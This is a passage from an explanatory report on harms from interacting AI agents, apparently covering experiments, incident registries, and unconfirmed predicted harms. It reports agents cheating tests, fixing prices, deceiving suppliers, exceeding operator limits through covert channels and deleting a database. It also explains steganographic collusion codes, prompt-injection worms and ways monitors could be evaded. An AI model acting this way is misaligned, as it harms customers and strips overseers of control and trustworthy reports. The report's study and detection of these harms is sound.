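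Many of the experiments also deliberately gave agents tasks that they could not complete as asked. Vaid's agents could pass every test only by cheating, Cahyono's could not check work properly, and Anthropic's had instructions that could not all be carried out. OpenAI also unintentionally gave its agents some impossible hacking tasks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody knows how often ordinary users set such tasks, so we cannot convert the rates from these experiments into a rate for customers.

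Most of the simulated agents had no owner who might have intervened. Some of Anthropic's feuding agents asked for a human to settle their dispute, and in a real company someone might have answered. A locked account or an unexpected bill would also attract attention. Owners would have less reason to stop a cartel that was making them money, and Andon Labs' simulated management never intervened.

Agents may also behave worse because they recognise a simulation. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered doing it under the name "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers were simulated. The Arena might therefore be a poor guide to real shops, but an agent can apply the same reasoning to real people. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the Mythos 5 agent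 that tried to plant malware in a stranger's project sometimes treated the maintainer as part of a simulation.

Rates measured in one model can be very different in another. Vaid's figures of 94%, and of 44% against 2%, all come from gpt-5.6-luna. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Not all Claude models resist bad examples, however. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, since an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models.

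A new version can also improve in one respect but not another. Opus 5.5 stayed out of cartels but still deceived its simulated suppliers. In one game it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were what its previous distributor had charged.

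## Predicted harms with no confirmed case

Researchers have predicted several harms that nobody seems to have confirmed, including a market crash caused by language-model traders, collusion through hidden messages, and a military clash between automated systems. One software worm has reportedly attacked AI tools, but it is unclear whether agents helped it spread. Many copies of one model have misbehaved at the same time, though only mildly or in tests. Other cases are hard to find in incident registries because most do not record whether agents interacted.

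### What the registries contain

The Agent Incident Registry, run by the security company Enkrypt AI, had 487 records in September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) analyse them in *The Agent Incident Registry*. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage depends mainly on what people submit. Of the 336, 242 describe security weaknesses that someone reported or researchers demonstrated, and only three of those involved realised harm. The other 94 cover real attacks and accidents, and 78 of them involved realised harm.

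The registry has labels for attacks on multi-agent systems, for tampering with messages between agents, and for failures that spread. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of the records with these labels involved actual harm, so their analysis gives no count of multi-agent harms. The labels would also be an imperfect guide, because a fault that spreads between one agent's sessions can count as a spreading failure. The registry covers only generative AI and physical machines such as self-driving cars, so it excludes the pricing programs at German petrol stations.

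The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 24 kinds of risk, including "multi-agent risks" such as conflict, collusion and cascading failures. The tracker's written findings don't include a count of multi-agent incidents, but the number is probably small. A smaller version on the AI Incident Database site covers 988 incidents and has no multi-agent category. It places 261 in the broader group of AI safety failures and limitations. In 253 of these, the system was not capable or reliable enough, which leaves at most eight for everything else in the group.

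METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026 in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and two from companies that asked not to be named. METR scores each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people, but does not say how many cases involved several agents. This definition would also exclude most collusion, because an agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner wants.

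Only one of these collections, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), gives a clear count. It covers 22 reports of language-model agents exceeding the limits their operators had set. Seven of these, including the attack on Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's incident, involved several agents. In all seven, the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had intended for that purpose. One group used an abandoned public wiki as a message board.

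All seven happened during training or testing. Only one of the 22 cases happened in ordinary use, when a single agent deleted a company's database. But Bouke included only cases for which a developer, evaluator or public body had published its own account, and developers report more about their own tests than about what happens on customers' computers. The definition also excludes agents that follow criminals' instructions.

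### Why the counts are not rates

None of these registries has the denominator needed to calculate a rate, such as the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they attempted. The incident counts are also unreliable, because they depend on who looks for incidents. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* warns in its notes that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". A single security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Without that site's records, the share with realised harm would rise from 24% to 31%.

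Which incidents get recorded also depends on press coverage. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Several dated from 2023 or 2024 and were added because Atherton had been searching news from south-eastern Europe. Seven of the 109 were failures of agents or automated workflows. In one, an agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. Atherton's short descriptions of the seven do not mention any harm from agents responding to each other.

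Company disclosures seldom make up for missing news coverage. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the US-listed companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. US law requires these companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, which may not include harm to other people. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

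Reports can also come late. Bouke describes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 14 weeks after the agent reached the portal. Such reports also tend to describe the successful attempt and omit the number of failed ones.

Incident databases can fail to record an interaction between AI systems even when it was well reported. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of incidents drawn from news reports, records the AI systems involved, the cause and the harm, but has no separate field for whether the systems responded to each other. The MIT tracker allows only one kind of risk per incident, so the attack on Hugging Face could count as a cyberattack, an AI pursuing its own goals or a multi-agent failure, but only one of these. One of the experts surveyed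 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If that is right, a database that allows one category per incident will tend to undercount multi-agent failures.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has compared its automatic sorting with human judgement on only ten incidents (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). These cannot cover all 24 categories, so the accuracy of any figure for multi-agent incidents would be largely unknown.

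### How a research finding becomes an entry

The OECD runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI into entries, with explanations written by AI. An entry from March 2026, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, covers research by MIT, Stanford and others on how interacting agents could destroy systems or use up resources. The entry is classed as a hazard because, according to its explanation, the research describes tests and not an actual loss. That is correct under the OECD's definitions, but anyone who counts every entry in the monitor as an incident will count this research as a harm.

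A later OECD entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), is more misleading. It describes an experiment in which agents burned buildings and stole from each other in a simulated world. The explanation says the experiment shows "real realized harm", although the buildings and their owners were not real. Allmendinger and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each of the monitor's reports for actual harm before including it.

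### A crash caused by language-model traders

Central banks have warned that trading models could all sell at once. The evidence is indirect. Different language models often make the same mistakes, and in simulated markets they react quickly to each other's prices. Nobody has shown that language models control enough money in a real market for one model's sales to set off sales by others and cause a crash.

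Exchange records would show the sales but not the reasons for them. To establish the cause, a regulator would need to know which model placed each order and what it had read beforehand. The regulator could then replay the decision with the same news but a steady price. If the model still sold, the news alone was enough to cause the sale. Otherwise, the sale depended on the falling price, which other sellers had caused. Nobody could run this test on the programs of 2010, because their instructions were secret. It would work for a language model only if the firm had kept its logs and the exact version of the model.

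### Collusion through hidden messages

Agents can hide a message in text that looks ordinary to a human reader, a technique called steganography. Two sellers' agents might agree that "sturdy" in a product description means 1 and "durable" means 0. Ten such choices give 1,024 combinations, enough to specify any price from $0 to $10.23.

Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could collude secretly in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. Most did poorly, but GPT-4 did markedly better than the others, and today's models are far more capable. Anderson expects training to add to the danger. If colluding earns a high reward and a monitor penalises only the collusion it detects, training favours collusion that is harder to detect. Developers also reward agents for keeping their messages to each other brief, which may make the messages harder for people to read.

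OpenAI's test agents concealed where they were talking by using filenames in a software storage service as a message board, but they wrote in plain English. No one has yet observed deployed agents causing someone to lose money by exchanging information that a person reading their messages would miss. METR found no case among its 44 in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. This is mildly reassuring, but a list of discovered incidents cannot include any that agents concealed successfully.

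An investigator would need both sides' messages, and could then rerun the agents with every message reworded. If "strong" replaced both "sturdy" and "durable" and the prices stopped moving together, the agents had probably been coordinating prices through their choice of words.

### A prompt injection that spreads by itself

An agent worm is a prompt injection that includes an instruction to pass it on. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one for AI email assistants in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. An assistant that processed an infected email could leak personal data and copy the injection into its own messages, which infected the next assistant. Anderson cites similar work from 2024 by Lee and Tiwari.

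Whether a worm spreads depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects. Suppose an infected assistant emails 20 people. If one in ten of them has an agent that reads email unprompted, and three in ten of those agents follow the worm's instructions, each infection causes 0.6 new ones on average and the worm dies out. If half of the 20 people have such agents and the same share follow the instructions, each infection causes three new ones on average. A worm that fails this year could therefore spread next year with the same text, because more people use agents.

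Planted instructions can reach agents through shared components as well as by email, and Microsoft (2026) added this route to its list of the ways agents fail. Agents read plain-language descriptions of the tools they use, often from public collections. An attacker can change an agent's behaviour by editing a description without touching any program code, so software that looks only for malicious code could miss the attack.

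The closest reported case to an agent worm may be SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that appeared on npm, a site where programmers get JavaScript packages. *Incidents Index*, an anonymous list, dates it to 20 February 2026 and reports that it poisoned AI tools. But an ordinary worm can do that while copying itself by conventional means, and the list does not record whether any agent passed on the instructions. To confirm an agent worm, investigators would need logs showing the same instruction entering one owner's agent, leaving in that agent's output, and then entering and leaving the next owner's agent in the same way. The attacks on Moltbook and on an AI code reviewer do not show such a chain.

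### Military escalation between automated systems

Two automated defence systems could escalate much as the booksellers' programs on Amazon did. If each system sends one more drone than it detects on the other side, both will soon have sent all their drones, even though neither government ordered an attack.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated international crises. Each model played the leaders of eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The results show that language models are not reliably cautious in such a role, but they are little evidence of how likely a real clash is, because the models had only the information the researchers gave them and no officer could overrule them.

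No one has observed an exchange in which each side's software reacts to the other's with force, faster than people can intervene. Automation can kill people by mistake, as it did when an American missile system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, but that system was not responding to another automated system.

Proving that this had happened would take time-stamped records from both militaries, including what each system detected and who approved each action. Those records would probably be secret. A country that was attacked would have good reason to say so, but it could not show from its own records whether a person or a program had ordered the attack. News-based registries might therefore list the clash as an ordinary border incident or omit it.

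### Many copies of one model misbehaving at once

This prediction has already come true in a mild form. An update in April 2025 changed how GPT-4o treated its users all at once, making it excessively flattering. On Moltbook, a new checklist halved the number of posts per day. Anderson worries about agents turning against their users or attacking outsiders in large numbers, which happened in neither case.

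Anderson calls this a "sudden turn" and argues that it does not require a model with a secret long-term goal. A model might behave well except in one kind of situation, such as when it is stuck on an impossible task. If thousands of copies meet that situation together, they may all misbehave at the same time.

Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Agents could pick up bad ideas from each other, as they did when hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. Or something in a shared environment, such as a file that every agent at a company reads, could affect all of them directly. Only the spread from agent to agent would pass the interaction test, since a shared file is a common cause.

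Ordinary safety tests could miss the risk of many copies of a model failing at once. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about ten misbehave every day, and staff learn to deal with them. If they all fail in response to the same trigger, which appears on one day in 1,000, nothing happens for years and then all 10,000 misbehave together. Both cases average ten failures a day, so a test that measures only the average would give the same result for both. A monitor that runs on the same model might fail on the same day, so Anderson recommends using one from a different family of models.

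There is some evidence against the prediction. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, though Anderson suspects this is hard to simulate realistically. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards.

A model's provider is best placed to notice copies of the model suddenly misbehaving, because it can compare what all the copies were doing at the same moment. To find the cause, it would also need to know which files and messages each copy had read, and in what order. If copies misbehaved before reading anything from another agent, that would suggest a shared trigger.

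### Rare, or merely unseen?

These harms may have no confirmed cases because they are rare, or because agents have had few chances to cause them. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another.

A short record with no incidents proves little about how rare a harm is. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*. Suppose 1,000 companies connect their agents to other companies' agents for a year and nobody reports a worm. The true rate is probably below 3 per 1,000 companies a year if every worm would be reported, but it could be as high as 30 per 1,000 if only one in ten would be. Nobody knows how many companies have connected their agents in this way or what share of cases would be reported, so this calculation is not yet possible for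 any of the five predictions.

Still, the lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against some harms than others. A worm that infected thousands of agents would leave copies of itself in thousands of places, and security companies make money by finding worms. A large sudden turn would also be hard to miss. Both are therefore fairly unlikely to have happened on a large scale, although small cases could have gone unnoticed. Everyone would notice a market crash, but investigators might never learn that language models had caused it.

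The lack of confirmed cases of hidden collusion is very weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the agents would be trying to avoid detection and their customers would be unlikely to notice. Military systems are nearly as hard to assess from outside, because the people with the records have strong reasons to keep them secret.
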